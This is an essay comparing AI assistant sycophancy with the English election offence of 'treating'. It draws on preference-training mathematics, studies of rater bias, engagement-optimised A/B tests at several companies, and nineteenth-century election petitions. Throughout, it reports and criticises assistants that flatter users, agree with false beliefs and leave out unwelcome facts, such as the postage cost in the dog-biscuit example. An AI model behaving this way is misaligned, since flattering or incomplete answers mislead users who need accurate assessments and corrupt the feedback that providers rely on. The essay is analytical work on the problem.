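# When an AI assistant's effort to please users becomes a corrupt inducement

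## How AI assistants come to please their users

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots that run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. People ask them for facts, code, help with writing, and often advice about their own lives and work. The assistants have a well-documented tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

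A user asks an AI assistant for its opinion of a plan to sell gourmet dog biscuits by subscription. The plan leaves out the cost of postage and assumes that one dog owner in a hundred will sign up in the first year. The assistant calls the plan excellent, compliments the user's instinct for the market and offers to draft a letter to investors, but never mentions the postage. This example is invented, but users have described the same pattern in Reddit discussions, which Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. One poster, who relied on ChatGPT for a startup, tested it by deliberately proposing bad ideas and reported that it supported them regardless of merit.

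A dinner guest who praised the plan would just be polite, but an accountant who praised it would be doing the job badly, and doing so to keep the client would be worse. The assistant's case is awkward because it talks like a dinner guest, but people consult it as they would an accountant, and the company behind it wants to keep them as customers.

Election law has long dealt with a similar problem. When candidates feed people, it is mostly ordinary hospitality, which British law allows. But it is an offence, called treating, to give food, drink or entertainment corruptly in order to sway votes. The voter enjoys the meal and may not feel bought, but a choice that should rest on the candidates' merits now rests partly on the meal. An AI assistant's praise for a weak business plan is also pleasant and free, and the user who gets it goes on to choose whether to trust the assistant and whether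 to come back. If lawyers can tell hospitality from a corrupt inducement, their distinctions might also separate politeness from something worse in a chatbot. This is a proposal, not legal doctrine, and it could fail because users and assistants differ from voters and candidates.

*Accommodation* is any adjustment of an assistant's answer or manner to what a user likes, whether or not it helps the user. Much of it is harmless, such as writing shorter paragraphs for someone who hates long ones. *Sycophancy* is accommodation beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant, such as calling the biscuit plan excellent. The *provider* is the company that trains an assistant, runs it and gains from its use. *Engagement optimisation* is the provider's practice of choosing a model or design because it makes users return more often or stay longer. For example, a provider might try two versions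 on the public and keep the one with more returning users. This does not always produce sycophancy, since a faster app also brings people back, and sycophancy can arise even in a company that never looks at its return rates.

People usually flatter to gain something. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out that an AI assistant has no career to advance and no self-interest in the ordinary sense. They trace its sycophancy to training data, optimisation objectives and design choices. People at the provider make those choices, so the details of training matter here.

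### From ratings to a trained model

*Preference training* moves a model towards answers that people, or a model of people's ratings, score highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual procedure. The developer starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and from examples of good answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. After many such choices the developer fits a *reward model*, a separate network that gives any answer a numerical score, so that the gaps between scores match the raters' choices as well as possible. The common assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that

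$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a wider gap means a more predictable choice.

In the last step the developer optimises the assistant itself, adjusting it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty holds it close to the original model, because the reward model is only reliable for answers of the sort it has seen, and because without the penalty the assistant might collapse into repeating a few high-scoring replies. The best possible solution to this problem has a simple form:

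$$p_{\text{new}}(y)\;\propto\;p_{\text{old}}(y)\times e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to a certain prompt, $p_{\text{new}}(y)$ is the probability after training, and $r(y)$ is the answer's score. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and one common factor scales all the results so that they add up to one. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the reward move the trained model further from the original. The direct method of Rafailov and colleagues trains on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model, but is designed to reach the same solution.

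In the biscuit plan example, suppose the original model gives a flattering answer half the time and a frank one half the time, and raters prefer the flattering one 55% of the time. The reward gap that reproduces their choices is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4, so the raters' slight preference raises the rate of flattery from 50% to about 88%.

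The whole jump comes from β. At β = 1 the trained model would flatter 55% of the time, exactly as often as the raters liked it, while at β = 0.05 it would flatter 98% of the time. The starting point also matters. At β = 0.1, a model that initially flattered only 1% of the time would reach about 7%. These figures are an illustration, not a measurement of any real assistant. Real answers differ in many ways at once, real training only approximates the ideal solution, and raters also like answers to be correct, which often counts against flattery.

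Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, identified the general condition under which the procedure just described, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes agreement with a user's false belief more common. They proved that this happens exactly when, among the answers the original model would give, the agreeing ones have a higher average value of exp(reward/β) than the correcting ones. Very high scores have a large effect on an exponential average, so with strong optimisation a few agreeing answers with such scores can be enough. With weak optimisation only the plain average of the scores matters. Raters may then favour agreement in most pairs and still produce a reward that favours correction, if their preference is overwhelming in the few pairs where they prefer the correction.

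The same analysis yields a remedy. Whenever an answer endorses a false belief, a penalty is subtracted from the reward, just large enough that training does not change the rate of agreement. In the biscuit example the penalty would be 0.20, the size of the gap. The hard part is building a detector that recognises unwarranted agreement, which is often a tactful omission, and that keeps working while a model trains against it.

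### What raters reward

The early evidence on how often raters favour flattery comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants of the time. In one test, similar to the business plan example, they asked for comments on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution, then asked again with a remark added, such as that the user had written the piece or really disliked it. The feedback became warmer or colder to suit the remark, even though the text was the same each time.

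To find out why, they took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted the raters' choices from these labels. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. The effects were small, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, roughly the gap between 50% and the 55% in the worked example.

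"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" reports mixed results from optimising answers against human preferences, a finding that people who cite the paper tend to omit. One test sampled many answers and kept the one scored highest by the preference model behind Claude 2, an early Anthropic assistant. This reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy measured. During Claude 2's actual reinforcement learning, however, biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes increased. Some sycophancy was present before that stage, so rating data cannot be the only cause.

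Later work is more precise and, on the whole, reflects less badly on the raters. Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken view to factual questions, generated 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it for each question, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more frequent on those questions and less frequent on the rest. The same training can therefore teach an assistant to correct most errors but go along with a sizeable minority of them.

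The most recent re-examination is *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026). They objected that earlier studies often counted any agreement as sycophancy, even when the user was right. They graded answers from three preference datasets on how far each answer sided with the user and whether the user's claim deserved it.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
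|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers; the data Sharma and colleagues used) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public comparison site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties were the most common result everywhere, and much of the lean towards agreement came from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that raters like flattery and models learn it from them. That seems fair, with two reservations. First, they examined the ratings but did not train a model on them, and the worked example shows that even a small lean can be enough to affect training. Second, their breakdown shows a worrying exception in Chatbot Arena, where the gap was +23.4 points when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, compared with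 +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

Developers now use language models as well as human raters to score answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Although the prompt did not mention sycophancy, the criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". When they trained a small model on criteria for 20 such values, it agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The researchers had chosen those 20 because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. The result is therefore evidence that such criteria can make a model more sycophantic, but little evidence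 of how often they do.

### Live ratings and return rates

The raters described so far were mostly paid to compare answers, often under written guidelines. Once an assistant is on the market, its provider can also collect ratings from users, who click a thumb or leave a heart on answers about their own plans. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings lean further towards agreement when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, since someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to like a reply that shares it. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this conjecture, because visitors there vote on replies to their own questions, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways for it to prove much.

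*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its Meta AI chatbot on live user reactions. Users could mark a reply with a heart, and did so for about one reply in a thousand. The team trained a reward model to predict the hearts and added it to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active between 8 and 14 days later. In a live trial, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the baseline. Its tone became more "positive and bubbly", and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell somewhat. When this training was pushed too far, models learned to sign off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attract hearts but don't help users.

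The reaction button is still a rating, whereas return rates affect development through the *A/B test*, in which a provider gives one randomly chosen group of users a new version and another group the current one, and compares what the groups do. If the new version flatters more, and flattered users come back more, it does better in the test and the next round of development starts from it, even if nobody decided that flattery is good. This is like picking the highest-scoring of several answers, except that the provider picks among whole models and scores them by users' behaviour.

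Makers of companion chatbots optimised for engagement early and openly. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on signals from users' behaviour at Chai Research, a chatbot company, and used it to reject low-scoring replies. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. The fullest account comes from Meta. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) state that their models for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger "are optimized directly for product engagement metrics". They tested each new model against the current one for seven days, usually with a tenth of the traffic on each. They measured breadth (how regularly users engaged at all) and depth (how much active users engaged). Seven of eight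 new models outperformed their predecessors, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Across all 15 versions of the model, seven of which came before the public launch, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. Positive sentiment is not the same as sycophancy, but the team's main list of reply metrics includes positive sentiment and has no entry for unearned agreement, so a rise in unearned agreement could have gone unnoticed. The one version that failed suggests that the link between pleasing users and bringing them back is not simple. It scored highly with the reward model and used many emoji, yet its users engaged slightly less deeply than before. People can tire of being charmed, as several of the Reddit users quoted by Noshin and colleagues clearly had.

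These characters exist for entertainment. General assistants have other purposes, but A/B tests help to choose them too. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, explains that before a launch it compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in a small group of users. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well on that test, but OpenAI withdrew it within days as too sycophantic. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company rejects time spent as a measure of success but says it tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful. It often does, but the count doesn't distinguish people who come back for good advice from those who come back for praise.

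A provider could tell them apart by testing two versions that differ only in how much they flatter. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), a list of questions for AI companies, asks whether any company has run such a test and how it affected growth, retention and paid subscriptions. The trials at Meta and Chai do not distinguish them, because the versions tested differed in many ways besides flattery.

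## The legal line between hospitality and corrupt treating

Since the 1690s, legislators and judges have had to decide whether candidates who fed people were being sociable or buying votes. They have mostly decided by asking what the food was for. An election court cannot rerun a poll without the food to see whether the result changes, although an AI provider can run a similar test by comparing what users do with two versions of an assistant.

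### The offence in section 114

The current rule on treating is section 114 of the *Representation of the People Act 1983*, the main statute on British elections. The giver need not be a candidate, and can act through somebody else or pay only part of the cost. A supporter who covers the loss on a cheap supper is therefore as open to prosecution as the host who served it.

Treating covers only gifts of "meat, drink, entertainment or provision". Cash and jobs come under bribery, in section 113. Praise is on neither list, and no prosecutor could apply this wording to a flattering chatbot. If the law of treating is useful here, it is for how the offence is defined and how judges have distinguished hospitable dinners from corrupt ones.

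The gift can come before, during or after the election. The section also covers food given to one person to influence another's vote.

The purpose can take two forms, neither of which refers to a result. The giver may mean to influence someone corruptly to vote or to stay away. Or the giver may provide the food because someone has voted or abstained, or is about to, which looks more like a reward.

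An elector who corruptly accepts the food commits the same offence. The word "corruptly" protects ordinary guests, since eating a sandwich at a meeting and thinking no more about it is hardly corrupt.

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes treating as a "corrupt practice", the most serious class of election offence, in *The Regulation of the Campaign and Electoral Offences*, a research paper that accompanied its 2014 consultation on electoral law. The offence carries up to a year in prison, a winning candidate loses the seat, and anyone convicted is generally barred from elected office for five years. Prosecutions are rare, and most of what lawyers know about treating comes from election petitions, which are challenges to a result, especially those that judges heard between 1868 and 1911.

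### From William III to 1883

Mattinson and Macaskie (1892), in *The Law Relating to Corrupt and Illegal Practices*, trace the ban on influencing votes with food and drink to a statute of William III. Parliament replaced that Act and its successors in 1854 with an offence that only a candidate could commit. A candidate who treated corruptly owed £50 to anyone who sued for it, and a voter who corruptly accepted lost his vote. (The same Act imposed a small fine for giving a voter refreshment on nomination day or polling day, whatever the motive.)

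The 1854 offence had an obvious gap, and in a May 1882 debate reported in Hansard, the record of Parliament, one member asked what would stop people who were not a candidate's agents from opening the public houses and treating everybody. He assured the House that the wider offence he wanted would not cover a man who bought a friend a drink for reasons unconnected with the election, because the prosecution would have to prove the purpose.

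The Corrupt and Illegal Practices Prevention Act of 1883 closed the gap by making anyone liable for treating. It also listed treating with bribery as a corrupt practice, which a member called an "important change" in Hansard for June 1883. Mattinson and Macaskie thought that the definition had barely changed and that Parliament had mainly raised the penalties and widened the class of people who faced them. The 1983 Act repeats the 1883 wording almost exactly, including "meat" in its old sense of any food.

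### What "corruptly" adds

A candidate who gives a voter dinner commits an offence under section 114 only if he or she does so corruptly. The definition of the giver's offence uses "corruptly" twice, once for the giving and once for the influence, but the Act never explains the word. According to the Law Commission's paper, the courts took it to mean a specific intent to break the law, though some judges spoke of an "evil mind or intention". The definitions of more recent election offences omit the word and state what the offender must intend.

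A modern definition comes from *Erlam v Rahman*, a challenge to the 2014 mayoral election in the London borough of Tower Hamlets. Mawrey (2015), the election commissioner who tried the case, held that treating is corrupt when a person does it intentionally, knowing that it is wrong, and to induce votes. The same meal can therefore be lawful or criminal depending on what the host knows and intends.

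Victorian lawyers presumed that treating was lawful. In *The Corrupt and Illegal Practices Prevention Acts, 1883 and 1895*, the barrister and election agent Ernest Jelf (1905) wrote that treating is innocent on its face until the circumstances lead a court to conclude otherwise. He summarised Mr Justice Cave's judgment in the Norwich case of 1886, which comes closest in the old law to defining the limits of the offence. Cave excluded friends who take turns buying drinks, business partners who seal a bargain over a glass, people who give a porter or a servant something for a small service, and treats that aim only at general goodwill. He thought the Act covered treats that a social superior gives an inferior, which bring influence over the person treated, but only if they referred to a particular election and aimed to win somebody's vote.

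The exception for goodwill is the hardest of these to apply, because the goodwill a politician earns before an election can turn into votes. It is also the most relevant to AI assistants, since almost every company wants its customers to like it. On Cave's account, wanting to be liked is not corrupt in itself. The favour must also be connected to a choice that the recipient ought to make on other grounds.

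### Influence without a bargain

Section 114 does not require the voter to promise anything. The Law Commission's paper calls treating "a crime of influence rather than agreement" and distinguishes it from bribery, which it says needs a prior arrangement. This slightly overstates the contrast, because section 113 also covers money given before the poll to induce a vote, even if the voter promises nothing in return. The difference matters mainly for payments made after the poll, which the courts did not treat as bribes without evidence of an earlier understanding.

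An assistant's undeserved praise is analogous to corrupt treating rather than bribery, because treating doesn't require a bargain. A user who gets such praise has agreed to nothing and usually doesn't know that anyone wants something in return.

The law can punish treating severely even when no one bargained for votes. In 1911 an election court unseated Seymour King, the member for Hull Central, who had marked his twenty-fifth year in Parliament by giving coal to the poor and sweets to schoolchildren, who could not vote. Coal is neither food nor entertainment, which suggests that "provision" can be read broadly.

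The Law Commission uses the Hull case to show how strictly courts had applied the rule, but doubts that the rule still suits its purpose. Parliament was targeting two evils, the buying of elections through largesse and the drunken mobs that resulted. Neither is common now, but hospitality is. In some communities people expect a meal at the community centre, or tea and biscuits at a meeting, and the Commission sees a risk that the criminal law will intrude on conduct far removed from the original evils. It suggests that the offence may need more nuance.

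As the paper accepts, the word "corruptly" already protects ordinary hospitality such as tea and biscuits. But that protection depends on what a court later infers about the host's motives, so a local candidate can't be sure beforehand that the hospitality is legal. Chatbot designers will face the same uncertainty under any standard that depends on purpose.

### Hexham and Rochester

After the general election of 1892, judges hearing a series of election petitions had to say where hospitality ended and corrupt treating began. *The Law of Elections* (Seager, 1893) collects their remarks from the reports in *The Times*.

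The trouble at Hexham in Northumberland began with a supper in the village of Mickley in November 1891. Tickets cost eighteen pence, including unlimited drink, and local tradesmen gave some of the food. The candidate, Nathaniel Clayton, did not attend, and nobody made a political speech. A Mr Baty, secretary of the local Conservative Association, spoke about football. He also covered the evening's loss, and the following June he became Clayton's election agent.

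The organisers of another event, an entertainment at Chesters, sold railway tickets at reduced prices and tea below cost, and lost £35. Baty spent £102 altogether on such events. The judges found that he had paid for the Mickley supper and for another event in June 1892 to win people over to Conservative views, or confirm them in those views, and to get them to vote for Clayton. Their official report, which Hansard printed in January 1893, declared the election void because Clayton's agents were guilty of treating and of illegal practices, a separate and less serious class of offence.

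Cave, who also sat at Hexham, objected to the suppers because they used treats to make political principles popular. He had no objection to political associations that confined themselves to methods "likely to produce an effect upon the reason" of the people they addressed. He noted that the Chesters event was likely to raise Clayton's popularity with the many voters who had no great interest in politics, and that a small amount of treating could win a great deal of popularity. The objection is to winning support without giving people a reason for it, and it applies even if Clayton was the better candidate.

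The other judge at Hexham, Mr Justice Vaughan Williams, refused to make any of this a rule about suppers. Jelf (1894), in *The Corrupt and Illegal Practices Prevention Act, 1883*, an earlier edition of his book, quotes him as saying that guilt on a charge of corrupt treating is not a question of law: "it is a question of fact". No price or menu is corrupt in itself, and a court has to decide each case on its facts.

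Many lawyers had assumed that the Act did not cover subsidised entertainments like those at Hexham, and counsel said so when the Rochester petition was heard soon afterwards. Cave answered that no single Hexham event would necessarily have amounted to treating on its own. A court had to consider all the circumstances, including whether the giver provided such entertainment constantly or only once.

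The Conservative candidate at Rochester had given the local Constitutional Association £900 over three years. The association held evening receptions where a threepenny ticket bought ale, claret and sandwiches. Cave accepted that a political meeting could offer refreshments as an incidental comfort, but not that a gathering could be held for the sake of the refreshments. Threepence could not have paid for what people ate and drank, and he concluded that the association had supplied so much in order to influence votes. The member lost his seat, although Cave did not believe that he had known about the catering.

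### Forgiveness for small treats

That result follows from another part of election law, which makes a candidate answer for his agents even when they act against his instructions. Almost anyone who canvasses for him with his knowledge can be an agent. Many of these people routinely bought drinks for others, and Jelf reports that Mr Justice Wills thought it "preposterous" to suppose that they would stop at election time, since treating came as naturally to them as breakfast. On a strict view, an honest candidate could lose his seat because an enthusiastic helper bought a single round of beer.

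Section 22 of the 1883 Act therefore let a court excuse the candidate, and section 158 of the 1983 Act preserves the rule. The candidate has to prove four things:

- that neither he nor his election agent committed any offence, and that the treating went against their orders and without their connivance;
- that both of them took all reasonable means to prevent corrupt and illegal practices;
- that the offences were trivial, unimportant and limited;
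- that the election was otherwise free of corrupt and illegal practices on his side.

The member for Rochester failed because he could not prove the second.

This relief has never covered bribery. At Pontefract, in the same round of petitions, an agent paid a voter for coming to vote. The candidate knew nothing of it, and the judge said he was not at all to blame, but he lost his seat. Jelf defended the difference by arguing that people give each other food and drink every day but do not habitually hand over money for nothing, so a payment where canvassing is going on is suspicious in itself.

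Flattery should surely be treated like food and drink, because people exchange undeserved compliments all the time and it would be absurd to treat each one as a bribe. The law of agency is also a model for how to treat the provider, which trains the assistant and profits from it but does not choose the words of each reply. The provider would be responsible for the assistant's conduct by default, but could be excused for small lapses if it could show that it had really tried to prevent them.

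### Whether anyone has to be swayed

Treating came before the court again in *Erlam v Rahman*. In January 2014, four months before the election, about 600 people attended a free dinner at Canary Wharf, officially to celebrate Lutfur Rahman's three years as mayor of Tower Hamlets. The company that owns the estate provided the venue and paid for the catering, at a cost of well over £40,000. Rahman's photograph was on nearly every page of the brochure, and guests were given promotional mugs. His side claimed that the dinner was a fundraiser that brought in £56,000, but Mawrey did not believe this. He found that its sole purpose was to promote Rahman and his campaign, and that to that extent it met the criteria for treating.

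He then acquitted Rahman on this charge. The dinner was a long way from polling day, and there was no evidence that it had won over a single guest who was not already a supporter. A sterner judge might have convicted, Mawrey wrote, but he gave Rahman "the benefit of the doubt", as the criminal standard of proof required. (Rahman lost the mayoralty anyway, on other charges that included bribery.)

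The lack of a convert mattered because Mawrey had said the offence required both that the giver acted corruptly and that the treating corrupted at least one person and induced that person to vote for the candidate. He cited no authority for the second requirement. He may have taken it from his discussion of bribery, where he had relied on the Windsor case of 1874 for the proposition that a bribe must still affect the voter's mind at the time of the election.

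A requirement that the treating actually influence a vote is hard to find in the statute. Section 114 covers giving food "for the purpose of" influencing a vote, which a person can do without succeeding. It also covers food provided after the poll because of how someone voted, when nothing can change that vote. Parliament did include a test of effect elsewhere in the same Act. Under section 164, a court can cancel an election for general corruption without proof against the candidate or his agents, but only if the corruption was so widespread that it may reasonably be supposed to have affected the result.

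The judges of 1892 did not require proof that a guest had changed his vote either, as far as Seager's reports show. At Rochester, Cave reasoned that the association had supplied the refreshments to influence votes and that this was "consequently" corrupt treating. At Hexham the court condemned suppers that were meant partly to confirm existing Conservatives in their opinions, whereas Mawrey discounted the guests who already supported Rahman. Such proof would also be hard to obtain because ballots are secret. A court would normally depend on a guest's own word that the dinner had changed his vote, and a guest who said so might be confessing to corrupt acceptance.

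Mawrey's point is still fair if the absence of a converted voter counts as evidence about the host's purpose. A host who invites only loyal supporters is probably not trying to buy votes, but one who invites many undecided voters may well be. On that reading, proof that flattery changes what users do would help show why a provider tolerates it, but a critic could call the practice corrupt without identifying a particular user who was fooled.

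### What courts weigh

Hosts seldom admit to a corrupt purpose, so courts infer it from the circumstances. Openness counts in the host's favour. In the St George's case, from the 1890s, a candidate gave out food tickets at a time of great distress. The court found no corrupt treating, partly, Jelf records, because he gave them openly and to men and women, voters and non-voters alike. A similar case at Haggerston, also in London, divided the judges. The candidate usually gave something to charity on his birthday, and this time he arranged for sixpenny food tickets on his visiting cards. While the offer was still open, a member of the local Unionist association wrote to the newspapers and described it as the gift of "the Unionist candidate". One judge thought this was enough to void the election and the other did not, so the result stood.

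Timing matters in much the same way. A gift made long before an election can be just as corrupt, as the St George's court said, but the longer the interval, the weaker the inference that the giver meant to win votes. On bribery, modern practitioners' books still rely on old cases to suggest that when someone pays a voter close to polling day, the accused bears more of the burden of proving that the payment was innocent. The Law Commission's paper doubts that the legal burden shifts in this way and thinks the judges were only drawing a natural inference. Judges haven't drawn it consistently. The Mickley supper was held more than seven months before the 1892 election and helped to unseat a member, while an interval of four months helped to clear Rahman.

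A host who carries on as usual is in a stronger position than one who suddenly becomes generous. The Solicitors' Journal's *Election petition cases* (1886) lists among the points settled that year that a customary school feast is not corrupt treating. That point came from the Aylesbury case, where the candidate had given the feast for many years and did no more than usual this time, though he expected to stand at the coming election and far more people came than ever before. In the Worcester case, Wills took the same view of a man who regularly bought drinks for everyone at fishing society meetings, and said that "no man was bound to abstain from hospitality because an election was pending". Habit is not always an excuse. The Montgomery petition involved a committee man who was often drunk and, when drunk, treated nearly everyone he met. One judge thought him merely unsuitable for the committee,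 but Wills would have unseated the member for carelessly choosing him.

Local custom can make a treat unremarkable even when the host has never given one before. This is why Cave excluded rounds of drinks between equals and drinks to seal a bargain from corrupt treating, and why the Law Commission's paper raises a concern about places where a meeting without food would seem rude. A court can use custom to judge what people would have expected without an election, and so how much of the generosity still needs explaining.

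Finally, courts consider the amount provided. The St George's court said that attracting people to meetings with moderate refreshments was not necessarily corrupt, but that it might infer a corrupt intention if the refreshments were excessive or provided on many occasions. No judge set a specific limit. At Rochester, Cave compared what people consumed with what they had paid and with what a political meeting needed, and the member lost his seat over refreshments supplied on a threepenny ticket. The charge of treating failed in the Canary Wharf case, although the dinner cost more than £65 a head and the guests paid nothing.

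## Whether a user can be treated as a voter can

A free supper is only corrupt treating if somebody has a vote to give. People who use AI assistants have no vote of that kind, so the comparison depends on whether something they do is enough like voting. The argument that it is has four premises:

1. Users make choices that ought to track merit. They rate answers, come back or stay away, decide whether to believe what they read, and decide whether to pay.
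2. The provider gains from those choices.
3. Pleasing users can sway the choices without giving them a reason to choose that way.
4. Swaying such a choice with a pleasant gift corrupts it, even if nobody strikes a bargain.

If all four premises are true, a provider that wins users over with unearned praise commits the same kind of wrong as a candidate who wins votes with free meals. The wrong may be less serious, and the argument doesn't imply that it is a crime. Every premise is open to objection, and some of the objections partly succeed.

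### Choosing on a whim

A vote is a public trust because its result binds everyone, including people who voted the other way and children who could not vote. A user who picks a chatbot because it is fun does not impose that choice on anyone else. People also choose cafés for the music and cars for the colour, and these appeals to their tastes are not considered corrupt.

But voters may choose on a whim too. No law stops anyone from voting for the taller candidate, and with a secret ballot nobody would find out. The law of treating mainly restrains the host, and a guest who simply eats the supper has done nothing wrong. So a user's freedom to choose for a silly reason doesn't settle what the provider may do to influence the choice.

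It also matters which choice the user is making. A person may reasonably buy a subscription for fun, much as they might buy a car. But someone who asks whether the biscuit plan will work wants a correct answer, and can't sensibly trust one for being nice to read. That standard comes from the question, so it applies whether or not the user owes anything to the public. Ratings fall somewhere in between, because a user may give a thumbs-up to a good answer or just to one they enjoyed.

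The objection therefore holds for some choices, such as keeping a companion chatbot because it is charming. It also limits how serious the wrong can be when a user's mistake harms only that user. A year in prison may be a fair maximum sentence for distorting an election, but it would be far too harsh for a compliment about dog biscuits.

### What the provider gains

Providers want people to choose them, but they may gain nothing from pleasing a particular user. A candidate who wins over a guest gets a vote, whereas a subscriber on a flat monthly fee who chats for three more hours uses more computing power without paying more.

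A provider gains from the combined effect of many conversations, through renewed subscriptions, the active-user numbers that investors look at, and ratings that become training data. A habit of compliments across millions of conversations could therefore be worth a great deal to it, even though a single compliment is worth almost nothing. Cave likewise judged the Hexham events as a series.

The point that providers also gain when users choose well is harder to answer. Most people presumably return to an assistant because it is useful, and a company that profits from that is doing nothing suspicious. Providers do gain when users return, but this shows only that they have a motive, as all candidates do, including those who never buy voters a drink.

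### Warmth as part of the product

Warmth may well be part of what a user is buying, whereas a dinner for voters has nothing to do with a candidate's fitness for office. People value a patient tutor, or a barman who remembers their name. Election law also allows candidates to please voters by promising lower taxes or a new bypass, since these are what the voters are voting about. If an assistant's warmth is like the bypass, a provider that supplies more of it is just offering a better product.

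The answer depends on separating an assistant's manner from its verdicts. If a user learns that the assistant would have said the same thing to anyone, its patient tone keeps its value, as a nurse's gentleness does when every patient receives it, but "Your plan is excellent" becomes worthless, because it was only worth hearing if it was about this plan. The Reddit poster who fed ChatGPT deliberately bad ideas was testing whether its praise depended on the idea. An assistant that is friendly and still mentions the postage is like a political meeting that happens to serve sandwiches, which Cave would have allowed.

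This doesn't work for everything. A marathon runner is glad to hear "you can do it" from a crowd that shouts it at everyone, and some encouragement from an assistant may be like that. Users who ask outright for flattery are an even harder case.

Nor is it always wrong to influence people without giving them reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which its author revised in 2026, gives the example of dressing up for a date or an interview. One smart outfit is poor evidence of what a person is like from day to day, but it would be odd to call it manipulation. One likely reason is that interviewers know that candidates dress up, and allow for it. Users can only allow for an assistant's praise if they know how freely it praises, and the provider is in a much better position to know that. (Whether praise actually changes what users judge and do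 is a question for experiments.)

### Whether the wrong is really deceit

Perhaps the comparison with treating is unnecessary. The food at Rochester was real, but praise for a plan that will lose money on every parcel is false, and telling people false things in order to gain by it is deception. The Leaflet's *Understanding Sycophantic AI systems*, a legal commentary, raises the question of whether flattery by design is deception in law, and points out that the Federal Trade Commission in the United States already polices deceptive business conduct.

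If an assistant states a falsehood, deceit is probably the simpler and graver charge. But an assistant can flatter the user who wrote the biscuit plan without saying anything false. The market may be growing, the packaging may be clever, and "excellent" is an opinion. The assistant only has to leave out the cost of postage. A broad definition of deceit would cover that omission, but it would have to be broader still to cover an enthusiastic tone.

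A more important gap is that the user makes two choices, one about the plan and one about the assistant. A user may recognise the compliment as flattery and know that the plan is poor, but still enjoy the compliment, click the thumbs-up and come back the next day. The provider has then gained a rating and a return visit through flattery rather than merit, without deceiving the user. The law needed an offence of treating as well as rules about lies because a voter who accepts a free supper isn't deceived either.

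Election law still treats the two separately. According to *The Regulation of the Campaign and Electoral Offences*, false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct fall under section 106 of the 1983 Act. In 2010 a court voided the election of the MP Phil Woolas because he had falsely claimed in his election publications that an opponent sought the support of violent extremists.

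An assistant's flattery is worse than a supper in one respect. Nobody at Mickley could have mistaken the food for an argument in favour of Clayton, but praise for a business plan looks like an assessment of it, so it makes the evidence the user asked for unreliable. Flattery is milder in another respect, because praise costs almost nothing and a rich provider can't outspend a poor one on it, whereas Parliament was worried about people buying elections. But judges also relied on bills as evidence, and praise doesn't produce any.

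### Where users come closest to voting

A user's rating of an assistant's answer is like a vote in that it may help choose the model others will use, and a small minority of reactions can decide the result. Meta AI's users rarely left heart reactions, but the ones they left helped train the chatbot for everyone. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had probably contributed to the sycophancy of its April 2025 update. Someone who rewards flattery about a business plan may therefore make the assistant a little less frank with a stranger who asks about chest pains.

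Most raters don't know that they are voting, so they can hardly betray the trust placed in voters. This excuses the users but not the provider, which knows that they are voting.

The provider's position has no parallel in the election cases. It supplies the treat, designs the ballot paper and counts the votes, but it also needs an accurate result, because ratings are one of the ways it learns which model is better. A provider that wins ratings with flattery misleads itself about its own product, while a candidate who wins votes with suppers still gets the seat unless a court takes it away. The provider therefore has a reason to stamp out sycophancy, whereas candidates had no similar reason to stop treating voters.

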